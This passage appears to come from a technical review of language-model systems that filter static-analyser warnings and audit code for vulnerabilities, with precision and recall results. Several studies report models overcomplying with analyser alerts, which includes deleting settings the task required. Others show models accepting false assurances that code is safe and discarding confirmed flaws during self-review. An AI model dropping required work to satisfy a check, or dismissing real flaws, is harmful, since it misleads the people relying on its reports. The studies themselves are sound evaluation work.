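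The agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 83 reports. Zheng and colleagues checked them all by hand and confirmed 68, a precision of 82%. The confirmed reports described 47 distinct bugs, and developers had confirmed or fixed 20 of these by publication. GitHub Copilot, using the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 215 reports on the same code. Its precision was 36%, and it found 37 distinct bugs. A reviewer had to read about six Copilot reports for each distinct bug, compared with fewer than two from the agent. Without the self-review step, the agent's precision was also 36%. There was no complete list of the bugs in these programs, so recall is unknown.

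The Ethereum study gives some evidence about recall because it started from the 15 known flaws. Kamba and colleagues' system derives a list of required properties from the specification, then tries to show that each program satisfies them. It found 8 of the 15 flaws with the properties it generated automatically, and all 15 when the researchers added seven properties by hand. However, they ran this experiment after the contest, so knowing the flaws may have influenced which properties they chose. The 8 of 15 result is a better guide to what the system would find in new code.

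The system reported 72 findings, of which 19 (26%) matched one of the 15 flaws, often with several findings matching the same flaw. Precision was 67% when minor problems and plausible but unconfirmed ones also counted as correct. The researchers traced the causes of 16 false alarms. Eight occurred because the system treated data from a trusted component as if an attacker controlled it, six because it misread code, and two because it misread a specification. The trust errors and misread specifications arose when the system derived the properties, so ten of the 16 false alarms began before it had examined any code.

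If code and specification seem to disagree, the model may have misread the specification. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) describes a system that links each rule it extracts to a section of the RFC. When a test reveals a mismatch, a model rereads that section to decide whether the rule or the program is wrong. The link also lets a human reviewer check one section instead of the whole document.

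In mobile-network software, specifications can also help rule out false alarms about missing checks that the program in fact performed at an earlier stage of a procedure. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks*, use the cellular standards to identify the stages of the procedure, then locate the code for each one. Their system found 84 new vulnerabilities in seven open-source implementations, and developers confirmed 83.

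### When the standard leaves a question open

Sometimes two programs behave differently because the standard doesn't say what to do. In a 5G network, the core can tell a base station to end some of a phone's data sessions. The standard gives no rule for when one of those sessions is no longer active. In tests by Dang and colleagues, the open-source program OpenAirInterface skipped that session and ended the others, while srsRAN rejected the command and disconnected the phone. An attacker who can insert one false session number could exploit srsRAN's response to disconnect a phone.

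Dang and colleagues built a system that searches for such gaps by asking narrow questions about each step of a procedure, such as which messages the receiver must accept and what state it should end up in. Using the small model GPT-5.4 mini, the system proposed 197 gaps. Two experts compared 157 of these with the standards, and both accepted 145. For the other 40, a code review confirmed that the two programs behaved differently. Precision was therefore 94% (185 of 197), but the experts had to read the relevant clauses for all 157 proposals they checked. The study reports no recall because nobody has a complete list of what the standards leave open.

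The researchers also gave whole specifications to two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and let them work as agents without the narrow questions. Of their 530 findings, 244 (46%) were genuine gaps. In another 185, the models reported an omission where the standard's writers had deliberately left a choice open. One model, for example, called a rule about network priorities incomplete while quoting the clause that lets each operator decide. Other cases are less clear because the text doesn't show whether the writers meant to leave the choice open, so someone who knows the protocol has to decide whether the standard needs changing.

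## How does splitting the task into small steps raise precision?

A model often leaves out part of the work when it has to trace a suspected flaw through several functions and give a verdict in one reply. *Incremental prompting* splits the task into a series of questions, each narrow enough that the model has only one thing to decide. The harness sends the code of another function only when the model requests it, and it fixes the format of each intermediate answer so that the next step can use it. At the end, it prompts the model to check its own conclusion. This method has raised precision considerably in several tests, but it has also made some models reject more of the real flaws.

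### A warning the analyser could not decide

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes LLift, an early system of this kind. LLift uses GPT-4 to look for places where the Linux kernel reads a variable before anything has set it. Such a variable contains whatever was in its memory before, so the kernel may misbehave or leak data.

LLift starts from the warnings of UBITect, a conventional two-stage analyser. The fast first stage produced about 140,000 warnings, most of them false. The slower second stage checks whether the program can follow the path in each warning, but it ran out of time or memory on nearly 40% of them. UBITect discards these undecided warnings, including any that point to real flaws.

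The code below is a lightly adapted version of one undecided case.

```c
if (sscanf(text, "%u.%u.%u.%u%n", &a, &b, &c, &d, &len) >= 4) {
    /* use a, b, c and d */
}
```

The function `sscanf` reads a network address such as 192.168.0.1, stores its four numbers in `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, and returns how many numbers it stored. If the text contains only two numbers, `c` and `d` stay unset, but the condition `>= 4` then fails, so the program never uses them and the warning is false. UBITect's first stage ignores the condition, and its second stage gets stuck in a loop inside `sscanf` that reads text of unknown length.

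LLift handles the case in two conversations. In the first, the model identifies the call that should set the variables, and then the *post-constraint*, the condition that must hold after the call for the program to reach the code that uses those variables. Here, the return value must be at least 4. If the program instead stopped whenever a call returned an error code, the post-constraint would be that the error code is zero. The prompt includes examples of both patterns because GPT-4 usually overlooked such conditions without them.

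In the second conversation, the model receives the call, the variables and the post-constraint. It identifies which variables the call must have set if the post-constraint holds, and which it may have set. It first reasons in ordinary English and then converts the result to a fixed format, because the researchers got worse answers when they asked for the format straight away. In their example, the answer lists `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` under "must". LLift treats only the variables on that list as safe, so it dismisses the warning.

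The same answer lists the fifth variable, `len`, under "may", on the mistaken grounds that `sscanf` sets it only if the return value is greater than 4. In C, `%n` stores the number of characters read so far but does not add to the return value, which can't exceed 4 here. The mistake does no harm because the warning does not concern `len`, but if it had, LLift would have kept a false alarm.

GPT-4 could interpret `sscanf` without seeing its code. For `p9pdu_readf`, a similar but much more obscure function, it requested the code, and LLift supplied it. The code showed that the function can stop early without setting the variable it was given. Its caller did not check the return value, so this warning was real. The model also checks its answer against a list of rules before each conversation ends, because it sometimes put a variable under "may" even when the post-constraint guaranteed that the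 call had set it. Cases took an average of 2.8 exchanges and 7,000 tokens.

### What each part contributed

Li, Zhai and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 undecided warnings. LLift automatically filtered out 182 that had no call that could have set the variable. Of the other 818, it reported 26, and 13 of those were real flaws. This precision of 50% is a large improvement on a list in which fewer than 2% of the warnings were known to be real.

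The evidence on recall is weaker. The researchers checked 300 of the 792 rejected warnings and found no real flaws. But if six of the 792 had been real, a sample of 300 would have contained none of them about 6% of the time, and LLift's recall would have been only 68%. LLift also reported all 52 flaws that UBITect had already confirmed, but these were easy cases in which no condition protected the variable.

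To find out what each part contributed, the researchers tested different combinations on 40 of the warnings, 13 real and 27 false.

| Parts in use | Real flaws reported (of 13) | False alarms (of 27) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple question | 2 | 15 | 12% | 15% |
| Post-constraint | 5 | 14 | 26% | 38% |
| Post-constraint, functions on request | 6 | 22 | 21% | 46% |
| Post-constraint, functions on request, self-check | 11 | 22 | 33% | 85% |
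| Post-constraint, functions on request, separate conversations | 6 | 5 | 55% | 46% |
| All parts | 13 | 2 | 87% | 100% |

Letting the model request functions increased false alarms from 14 to 22 at first. According to the researchers, the model tended to neglect the post-constraint unless they also split the task or added the self-check. Splitting the task into two conversations reduced false alarms from 22 to 5 but did not increase the number of real flaws found. The self-check raised the number of real flaws found from 6 to 11 and left false alarms unchanged. Most of the gain in precision in this test came from splitting the task, while the self-check mainly improved recall.

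The bottom row overstates the full system's performance. The 13 real flaws appear to be the ones it had found in the larger test, in which case its recall of 100% was almost guaranteed. A third of these 40 warnings were real, which also makes high precision much easier to reach, so the 50% precision from the larger test is a better guide. Repeatability hardly improved. With one simple question, 10 of the 14 correct answers (71%) were the same in the first two runs, compared with 29 of 38 (76%) with the full system.

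The steps also did not suit every model. GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard often got the post-constraint wrong when the task was split, and Bard tended to answer from memory instead of requesting code. For these two, the researchers kept only the post-constraint examples. All of these models are now obsolete, but later systems kept the design.

### Questions about impact and checks

One of those systems, BugLens, sorts warnings about untrusted data in the Linux kernel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it replaces the question of whether a warning is real with two narrower ones.

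BugLens first prompts the model to work out what could happen if an attacker had complete control of the value, ignoring every check in the code for now. If even the worst outcome is harmless, BugLens drops the warning. For example, an analyser may warn that a sum overflows when the kernel adds a user's timeout to its clock, but the kernel compares times in a way that makes the overflow harmless.

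If the outcome could be serious, BugLens examines whether the checks in the program prevent it. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, the conference version of the paper, illustrates this with an example. The code below is a shorter version, in which `x` comes from the attacker and `op` is the dangerous operation.

```c
void check(int mode, int x) {
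    if (mode == 1) assert(x > 0 && x < 100);
    if (mode == 2) assert(x > 0);
}
void caller(int mode, int x) {
    check(mode, x);
    if (x <= 100) op(x);
}
```

The model first works out that the program reaches `op` when `x` is at most 100. It then traces `x` backwards and finds the call to `check`. Next, it summarises what `check` requires in each mode. In mode 1 the value must be between 1 and 99, in mode 2 it must be positive, and in any other mode there is no limit. Finally, it combines these facts and concludes that `x` can be any number up to 100, including a negative one, because nothing in the code restricts the mode to 1 or 2. If `op` uses `x` as a position in an array, a negative number lets the attacker access memory in front of the array.

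A model given only the simple question tends to classify the code as safe because a check exists. Requiring intermediate answers makes it determine whether that check applies on the path in question.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested BugLens on 251 warnings from Suture, an analyser for kernel code. Only 24 were real, so Suture's precision was 10%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens kept 33 warnings, including all 24 real ones, which raised precision to 73%. It also kept 3 of 24 CodeQL warnings, including the only real one. Each case cost about $0.10.

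BugLens did better than the earlier human review of Suture's warnings, which had kept 45 and dismissed four real flaws. However, the researchers found those four by rechecking warnings that BugLens had kept. They do not describe rechecking the 218 warnings that BugLens rejected, so a flaw that both BugLens and the earlier reviewers dismissed would count as a correct rejection. The 100% recall also excludes any flaws that Suture never flagged. BugLens takes a majority vote over several runs, which hid some misses in single runs.

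### Higher precision and more missed flaws

The researchers compared six models on 120 of the kernel warnings, of which 22 were real. The table gives precision and recall, calculated from their published counts, when the models were asked one simple question and when they went through the full set of BugLens steps.

| Model | Precision, one question | Precision, BugLens | Recall, one question | Recall, BugLens |
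|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 36% | 88% | 18% | 100% |
| o1 | 40% | 76% | 18% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 70% | 86% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29% | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 77% | 73% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% | 82% | 95% | 41% |

Precision rose for every model with BugLens, but Gemini and Claude missed many more real flaws. Claude missed 1 of the 22 with the simple question and 13 with BugLens, yet its F1 score rose from 44% to 54%. Judged by precision or F1 alone, Claude did better with BugLens, but a security team would probably prefer 50 extra false alarms to 12 extra missed flaws.

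A flaw that one step rejects never reaches the next, so the losses add up. If step $i$ keeps a share $r_i$ of the real flaws that reach it, then $k$ steps together keep

$$r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k.$$

Suppose a list of 220 warnings contains 20 real flaws, and each of three steps keeps 95% of the real flaws and 40% of the false alarms. About 17 real flaws and 13 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 9% to 57%, and recall is 86%. A filter's precision means little without its recall, because if each step kept only 80% of the real flaws, precision would still rise to 44%, but the team would lose about half of the real flaws.

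The published counts also show at which question each model rejected real flaws. DeepSeek R1 rejected four at the question about impact. Its final result was missing four, so it apparently rejected no more at the question about checks. Gemini and Claude rejected real flaws only at the question about checks, apparently because they too often judged that a check worked.

The instruction to ignore checks at first is meant to keep the model from rejecting real flaws early. Without it, o3-mini rejected 5 of the 22 real flaws at the first question. With it, the model rejected none but let through 38 false alarms instead of 13. That is sensible for a first step because the model can still remove false alarms at the second question but cannot recover a flaw it has already rejected.

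Detailed guidance helped with the second question. o3-mini missed 10 real flaws when the prompt included a question about checks but didn't explain how to analyse them, and none when the explanation was added. Part of the explanation distinguishes code that rejects a bad value from code that replaces it with a safe one. If a program replaces a value after copying it, the copy is still dangerous. The researchers wrote this guidance after seeing models make such mistakes, so the scores may be somewhat better than they would be on unfamiliar code.

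An early mistake can also give later steps wrong information. Four of LLift's 13 false alarms occurred because the model had not extracted the full post-constraint, so the next conversation started from incomplete information. Another five came from gaps that were already in UBITect's reports before the model started. A self-check cannot be expected to supply a fact that is missing from the conversation. It can also remove correct findings, and in the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, models reviewing their own findings discarded about one in ten confirmed vulnerabilities.

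Designers can limit the damage by having the system keep a warning when in doubt. LLift keeps a warning unless the model is sure that the call sets the variable. *QASecClaw* sends warnings to a model in batches and keeps the whole batch if the model's reply fails to arrive or has the wrong format. The system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) uses program analysis to decide, and keeps a warning unless it can produce evidence of a false alarm.

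### When extra steps do not help

Some multi-step methods only ask the same question again. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 704 warnings about Java code from the analysers PMD and SonarQube. The warnings mostly concern quality rather than security, such as missing comments or inconsistent indentation. Whether such a warning is justified depends partly on a team's coding standards, so each prompt included a description of the rule, adjusted to match published standards. Each prompt also contained the relevant lines of code and a sequence of steps for the model to follow.

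With this single structured prompt, o4-mini classified an average of 87% of the warnings correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86% and the open-weight model OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B 83%. Accuracy varied widely between the four sets of warnings. All three models were right at least 89% of the time on one set, which consisted mostly of warnings about missing comments, but only 61% to 68% of the time on another.

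The researchers then took the two rules that had caused the most errors, one against reaching through one object to use another and one against unexplained numbers in code. On the 118 warnings from these rules, they compared the single prompt with a majority vote over five answers and with a debate, in which the model played a prosecutor, a defender, a critic and a judge in four separate calls. The table gives the share of correct answers.

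| Model | Single prompt | Vote over five answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 59% | 48% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 61% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 58% | 60% |

Only Gemini's decline in the debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so o4-mini's gains may be due to chance. With o4-mini, the single prompt cost 0.9 cents per warning, the debate 3.7 cents and the vote 4.6 cents. The rules tested were those on which the single prompt had made the most errors, which should, if anything, have favoured the debate and the vote.

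In the study, repeating a judgement on the same extract of code added little. This does not show that dividing the reasoning into steps is useless, because the single prompt already did so. With two of the three models, the vote and the debate also used higher temperatures than the single prompt, which may have affected the comparison. The results may not carry over to security flaws, where the answer depends less on a team's preferences.

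Steps are more likely to help if they bring in code the model has not yet seen. *Sifting the Noise* compared a plain prompt with agents on security warnings. One test used C and C++ warnings from after the model's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 36% of the false alarms with a plain prompt and 95% as an agent that could explore the project. After further tests, the paper attributed the gain mainly to moving between files and working over several turns, rather than to having more code in the prompt.

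This benefit also depended on the model. On the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java test programs, conventional analysers flagged over 92% of the harmless programs. The best agent reduced this to 6.3%, but DeepSeek Chat did better with a plain prompt than in any of the three agent harnesses. The agents that removed the most false alarms also tended to suppress more real vulnerabilities.

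Narrow questions can help without any new code. Naming the type of flaw in the prompt generally improved detection in the WordPress tests. BugStone-E2E gives its model specific suspicious places to judge instead of a whole program.

### How GitHub divides an audit

*AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* (2026) describes how GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, uses language models to sort CodeQL warnings. The team split this work into small steps because its models kept skipping parts of longer tasks. Each step starts with an empty context and stores its notes, with files and line numbers, in a database for the next step. Before anyone sees a report, the model checks it for missing or contradictory information, and the system dismisses reports that fail. The team found about 30 real vulnerabilities this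 way within a few months, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The team later extended the method to whole audits, which don't start from an analyser's warnings. *How to scan for vulnerabilities with GitHub Security Lab's open source AI-powered framework* (2026) describes the three stages. The model first divides the project into components and records what each is for, where outside data enters and what ordinary users are allowed to do. This prevents many false alarms. For example, a program meant to run its user's commands isn't flawed just because it runs them.

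In the second stage, the model suggests types of flaw that each component might have. It sometimes started investigating its own suggestions, so the prompt now includes an instruction not to. In the third stage, the model starts with an empty context and treats every suggestion as unverified. It has to cite the exact lines, describe a realistic attack and say what the attacker would gain. The prompt also includes a reminder that there may be no flaw.

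One audit found that any signed-in customer of a WooCommerce shop could view guests' orders, including names, addresses and phone numbers. This is the same kind of flaw as the missing check in the order page.

Models from the GPT-5 family made 1,003 suggestions across more than 40 projects and accepted 139 of them in the third stage. After removing duplicates, the researchers inspected the remaining 91 findings. They could not reproduce 20, judged 52 to have little impact and considered 19 serious enough to report. Precision was 78% if every reproducible problem counts and 21% if only serious ones do. GitHub does not report checking the 864 suggestions that the models rejected, so the recall of this stage is unknown.

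The team then tried a fourth step to remove findings with little impact. It filtered out about half of them but also marked down "a couple" of borderline vulnerabilities that the researchers had reported. If "a couple" means two, the step raised the share of serious findings only from 21% to 27% and lost about a tenth of the serious ones. GitHub prefers to keep more findings to avoid missing anything important.

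Newer models may need fewer instructions. In an interview for *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), Peter Stöckli, a researcher at the lab, said that earlier models needed more prompting for the same task, but that it is now possible to "overprompt" a model and restrict it too much. The best place to divide a task can also differ between models. The team therefore compares versions of a prompt and removes any instruction that has no visible benefit.

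Stöckli gave no figures, so the size of this effect is unknown, and none of the measurements of LLift or BugLens include a model from late 2026. But the results for Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 showed that a procedure that suits one model can make another reject real flaws. A team that changes models should therefore retest its old instructions on code with known flaws, because otherwise a prompt that makes the model reject almost everything could look like an improvement.

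## Which judgements can be handed to analysers and tests?

A team can use a language model to filter an analyser's warnings, to supply facts that the analyser lacks, or to propose flaws that a test then tries to trigger. But a filtering model dismisses some real flaws, an analyser that relies on a model's facts repeats the mistakes in them, and a test that triggers nothing may have missed a flaw.

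### When the model has the last word

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* measures how many real errors are lost when false alarms are filtered out, using 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, the code through which the system controls its hardware. Of the warnings, 40 were real errors and 160 were false alarms. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, could search the whole kernel and leave warnings undecided. It dismissed 124 of the false alarms but also 18 of the real errors. When instructed to avoid dismissing real errors, it still dismissed 11 of them, along with 123 false alarms.

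The loss is easy to overlook because the filtered list looks much better. After the more cautious filter, a reviewer would have 66 warnings instead of 200, and 44% of them would be real instead of 20%. Weaker models may not improve the list at all. In *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025), some models that sorted Semgrep's warnings about Java programs made its results less accurate, though newer models did better.

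### Why false assurances mislead more than false alarms

An analyser's output can also include guarantees, such as a note that the program has already checked a value. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how true and false notes change a model's verdict. They built a simple analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function, the conditions that hold at each one, and anything the function does not guarantee. They then gave models vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul and asked whether each was safe.

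The prompts came in six versions. One had no notes, one had all the true notes, one had only the true notes about operations that the repair affected, and one had only the true notes about other operations. The other two contained a false note, either that a vulnerable function had the check it was missing (a *false assurance*) or that a repaired function lacked the check it now had (a *false alarm*). The study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

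Adding all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points for the two configurations tested, which could be chance. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. Deepseek-chat flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when it had false assurances about the same operations. False alarms improved its verdicts on repaired functions from 67% correct to 79%, apparently by leading it to the line in question, where it found the check.

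Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this effect, because a false alarm cannot do much to a model that already flags almost everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A=\big[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance})-P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\big]-\big[P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{false alarm})-P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{true notes})\big].$$

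The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. If notes only made a model more or less likely to flag code in general, the brackets would be about equal and $A$ would be near zero. A positive $A$ means false assurances have the stronger effect.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models. The average $A$ was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. Kimi K2.6 was the only new model without a positive $A$, and it flagged 79% of the functions even when the notes were true. False assurances significantly reduced detection for four of the seven new models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

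A possible reason is that deepseek-chat could usually recognise a false assurance but seldom checked assurances unless asked. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check every note against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. In the same test, it rejected 45% of the true notes about missing guarantees. A filter that rejects alarms this readily could easily dismiss real flaws, as Codex did with the driver warnings.

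Rewording the prompt did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and could have been due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate call and then listing the refuted ones in the audit prompt worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on 300 unseen pairs without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. In an earlier comparison, removing the refuted notes without mentioning them helped less than listing them.

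The experiment used invented notes about single functions, and most of the models ran without their reasoning modes. An agent that can explore the project might check more, but a real analyser's mistaken guarantee might be harder to refute than an invented one. Until someone tests these possibilities, it makes sense to verify statements such as "this value is in range" or "this path cannot run" before a model uses them to call code safe.

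### Following a warning that is wrong for the task

Models can follow analyser alerts too readily when they write code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep after every line a model produced. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. The prompt included an instruction to follow the advice only if it did not conflict with the task.

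In one benchmark, the task required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, since the tests could not reach it otherwise. Semgrep has a rule against configuring a server this way. The rule fired in 83 cases where the program written without guidance had worked, and in 79 of them the models removed the required setting. Lunghi and colleagues call this *overcompliance*.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of working applications fell from 66% to 48%. The share that the benchmark's attacks could break also fell, from 32% to 22%, but an attack that cannot reach a server doesn't test whether its code is secure. The same model complied less often with another rule, which flags requests to user-supplied addresses. It kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases, often because the task called for it.

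This seems to contradict the finding that models doubt alarms, possibly because the tasks differ. An auditing model has to decide whether an alarm is right, while a model writing code is given the alarm as something to fix. This explanation is a guess, because no study has compared the two tasks using the same models and warnings.

Following the analyser's alerts also made code look more secure than it was. On a benchmark designed to trigger alerts, four guided methods increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate language model judging security confirmed a significant improvement in only 2. On another benchmark, Semgrep and a second analyser, Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed security tests. A scan without alerts is therefore weak evidence that generated code is secure. A team should remove alerts that conflict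 with the specification before the model sees them.

### Labels from the model, paths from the analyser

A language model can add missing functions to an analyser's lists of sources and sinks, because its training data may include other programs that use those functions.

*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) presents a system for Java based on this idea. The system first collects the outside library functions that a project calls and the project's own public functions. A model then labels those that could be sources or sinks for one type of flaw. CodeQL uses the labels to search the whole project for paths from a source to a sink. Finally, the model reviews each path and dismisses those it classifies as harmless.

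One flaw was in cron-utils, a library that reads schedules written as text. When a schedule is invalid, the library copies it into an error message and passes the message to a function that can interpret parts of it as code. CodeQL missed the flaw because it had no entry for this source and sink. With the model's labels, CodeQL reported eight paths, including the right one. The model then dismissed five false alarms.

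On 120 known vulnerabilities, one per project, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. The analysis finds a vulnerable path only if both its source and its sink are labelled correctly. IRIS found 36 with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks. If a model labelled 80% of sources and 80% of sinks correctly, and the errors were independent, only 64% of paths would have both labels right.

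Correct labels do not help if the analyser cannot follow the data between them. IRIS found only 3 of the 13 flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands, partly because some of the data passed through files that the program wrote. Wrong labels cause false alarms. On average, 85% of the paths that IRIS reported in a project did not pass through the repaired code, compared with 90% for CodeQL. Some of these paths may be other real flaws, so the percentages may overstate the false alarms. Li, Dutta and Naik checked 50 alarms by hand and judged that 27 pointed to code potentially open to attack. The final review by the model improved the results with GPT-4 but worsened them with the smaller models.

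The IRIS project page now offers 213 vulnerabilities in 49 classes, but the published results still come from the original version with four classes. *QLCoder* points out that IRIS also depends on a fixed set of query templates, so it cannot look for a type of flaw that has no template.

QLCoder removes that limit by having the model write the entire query. According to *Less Is More* (2026), it succeeded on 53% of the flaws in its version of the IRIS benchmark, and it did worse when the agent could compile and run queries without restriction. The 53% cannot be compared with IRIS's 46%, because QLCoder starts from the public description of each vulnerability. *ARQ* (2026) adds tests to this approach. Its model revises an existing CodeQL query for C or C++ and checks the revision against small programs that the system has run to confirm their behaviour.

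### A program instead of a verdict

Dismissing a warning is harder to justify than confirming one. A single run that triggers the error confirms the warning, but a warning is false only if no run can trigger the error. Some analysers can prove this for a small piece of code, but a whole kernel is too large for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* presents Evident, a system in which a model prepares a small piece of code for such an analyser but plays no part in deciding whether the warning is false.

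The simplified code below comes from one of the drivers. The array `items` has room for 16 numbers, and `value` comes from the user.

```c
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;      /* value has 64 bits */
int n = value;                       /* n has only 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];
```

The loop is unsafe, even though the first line seems to protect it. That line lets negative numbers through, and copying a 64-bit number into 32 bits discards its upper half, so some negative numbers turn into positive ones above 16. The loop then writes past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed this warning, although the manufacturer had patched the error.

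Evident starts with the analyser's report, which lists the untrusted value, the dangerous operation, the steps between them and the chain of function calls. The model chooses a function in that chain as the starting point and looks up the definitions it needs. It then writes a short C program that creates the necessary objects and calls the driver's real code. The study calls this program a harness, but "context program" is clearer because "harness" can also mean the software that runs a model.

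The model must not choose the values of numeric inputs. If it assumed that `value` was in its normal range of 0 to 16, the analysis would miss the error. The analysis must therefore cover every value that each input's type allows.

Evident then checks that the context program hasn't narrowed an input before the driver's code starts, that the analysis reaches the dangerous operation, and that it doesn't skip a reported step on the way. Models made all three mistakes. One model left a required function unconnected, so the driver took a different route to the same operation. When a check fails, the model receives the result and can revise its program a limited number of times.

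An analyser called Eva determines whether the error can be ruled out. It calculates a range of possible values for each variable, which may be wider than the true range but never narrower. So if no value in the range can cause the error, the error cannot occur in the context program. Evident dismisses a warning only if all three checks pass and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise it keeps the warning, including when Eva runs out of time or never receives an acceptable program.

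The table compares Evident with BugLens, in which the model decides after a series of narrow questions, on the same 200 driver warnings.

| Model | False alarms dismissed (of 160), BugLens | Real errors dismissed (of 40), BugLens | False alarms dismissed, Evident | Real errors dismissed, Evident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 | 102 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 | 14 | 98 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 132 | 17 | 94 | 0 |
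| GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 | 78 | 0 |

With GPT-5.5, Evident's overall accuracy was 71%, lower than BugLens's 76.5%, because accuracy gives a missed error the same weight as a needless warning. BugLens did worse here than in its own evaluation, partly because the researchers turned off BugLens's question about security impact and counted any error that could occur.

The researchers also tested which restrictions mattered. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and its results weren't checked, the system dismissed 9 real errors. Requiring full input ranges reduced this to 1, and adding the checks reduced it to 0. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 Eva's results and let it make the final decision. It dismissed 4 real errors that Eva had kept, and it dismissed 4 fewer false alarms than Eva did. In three of those four wrong dismissals, GPT-5.5 had misunderstood how C handles whole numbers.

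Evident is not guaranteed to catch every error. Eva's proof applies to the context program, which can differ from the real one in ways the checks don't catch. The researchers developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model, so the result on new code could be worse. A system that dismissed 7% of real errors would still have about a 5% chance of dismissing none of 40. All the warnings concerned kernel drivers, and 39 of the 40 real errors came from one analyser.

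The most common remaining error is a false alarm that Eva cannot rule out. With GPT-5.5, this happened for 57 of the 160. The main causes were Eva's limited precision and simplified stand-ins for functions that the driver calls. Each attempt cost about $0.50 and each warning took about ten minutes, so a team could run Evident first and have people review what is left.

### What counts as runtime evidence

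Running the program can confirm a flaw without relying on anyone's reading of the code. BugStone-E2E, which Wu and colleagues also used for the repeated Pillow scans, tries to do this for the findings that remain after its static stages. An agent builds the project once in an isolated environment. For each finding, another agent tries to reach the suspected operation and watches for a sign that the flaw occurred. The environment then resets for the next finding.

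Such signs include a crash or a report from a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that the compiler adds to catch errors such as reading outside an array. For flaws that cause neither, the agent looks for evidence that data it controls reached the dangerous operation. Across 14 projects, the static stages produced 2,933 findings.

| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| Runtime evidence | 644 |
| Rejected as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 |
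| Static argument but no runtime evidence | 382 |
| Not yet examined | 808 |

The system examined 2,125 findings. It obtained runtime evidence for 30%, judged 52% (1,099) false or unexploitable, and left 18% undecided. A model reviews the findings again before any test, so some of the 1,099 rejections may repeat the error of a filtering model. The system had not yet examined another 808 findings, 704 of them in the operating system FreeBSD.

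Runtime evidence of a flaw does not always mean that an outsider can exploit it. Only 224 of the 644 findings had a working demonstration of an attack, and only 62 met the system's strictest standard. To be convincing, a test also has to start where an outsider's data enters, because otherwise it can create a problem that the real program prevents. For example, a test that called the shop's `read_invoice` function directly with a forbidden file name would appear to confirm a flaw, even though the page that calls the function rejects such names.

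Tests can also check repairs. BugStone-E2E runs the demonstration attack on the repaired program, where it must fail, then removes the repair and runs the attack again, which must now succeed. The second run checks that the repair is what stopped the attack. All 23 repairs in a small trial passed, but the results came from the agents' own records, and Wu and colleagues did not rerun the tests. Passing also doesn't show that a repair covers every form of the flaw or leaves the rest of the program working, since a repair that breaks the whole program would also stop the attack.

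### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a finding has probability $p$ of being real, and the test triggers a real flaw with probability $d$ and never gives a false signal. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is real becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

With $p$ at 30% and $d$ at 60%, the probability falls to about 15%, which is low enough to justify examining other findings first but too high to justify closing this one.

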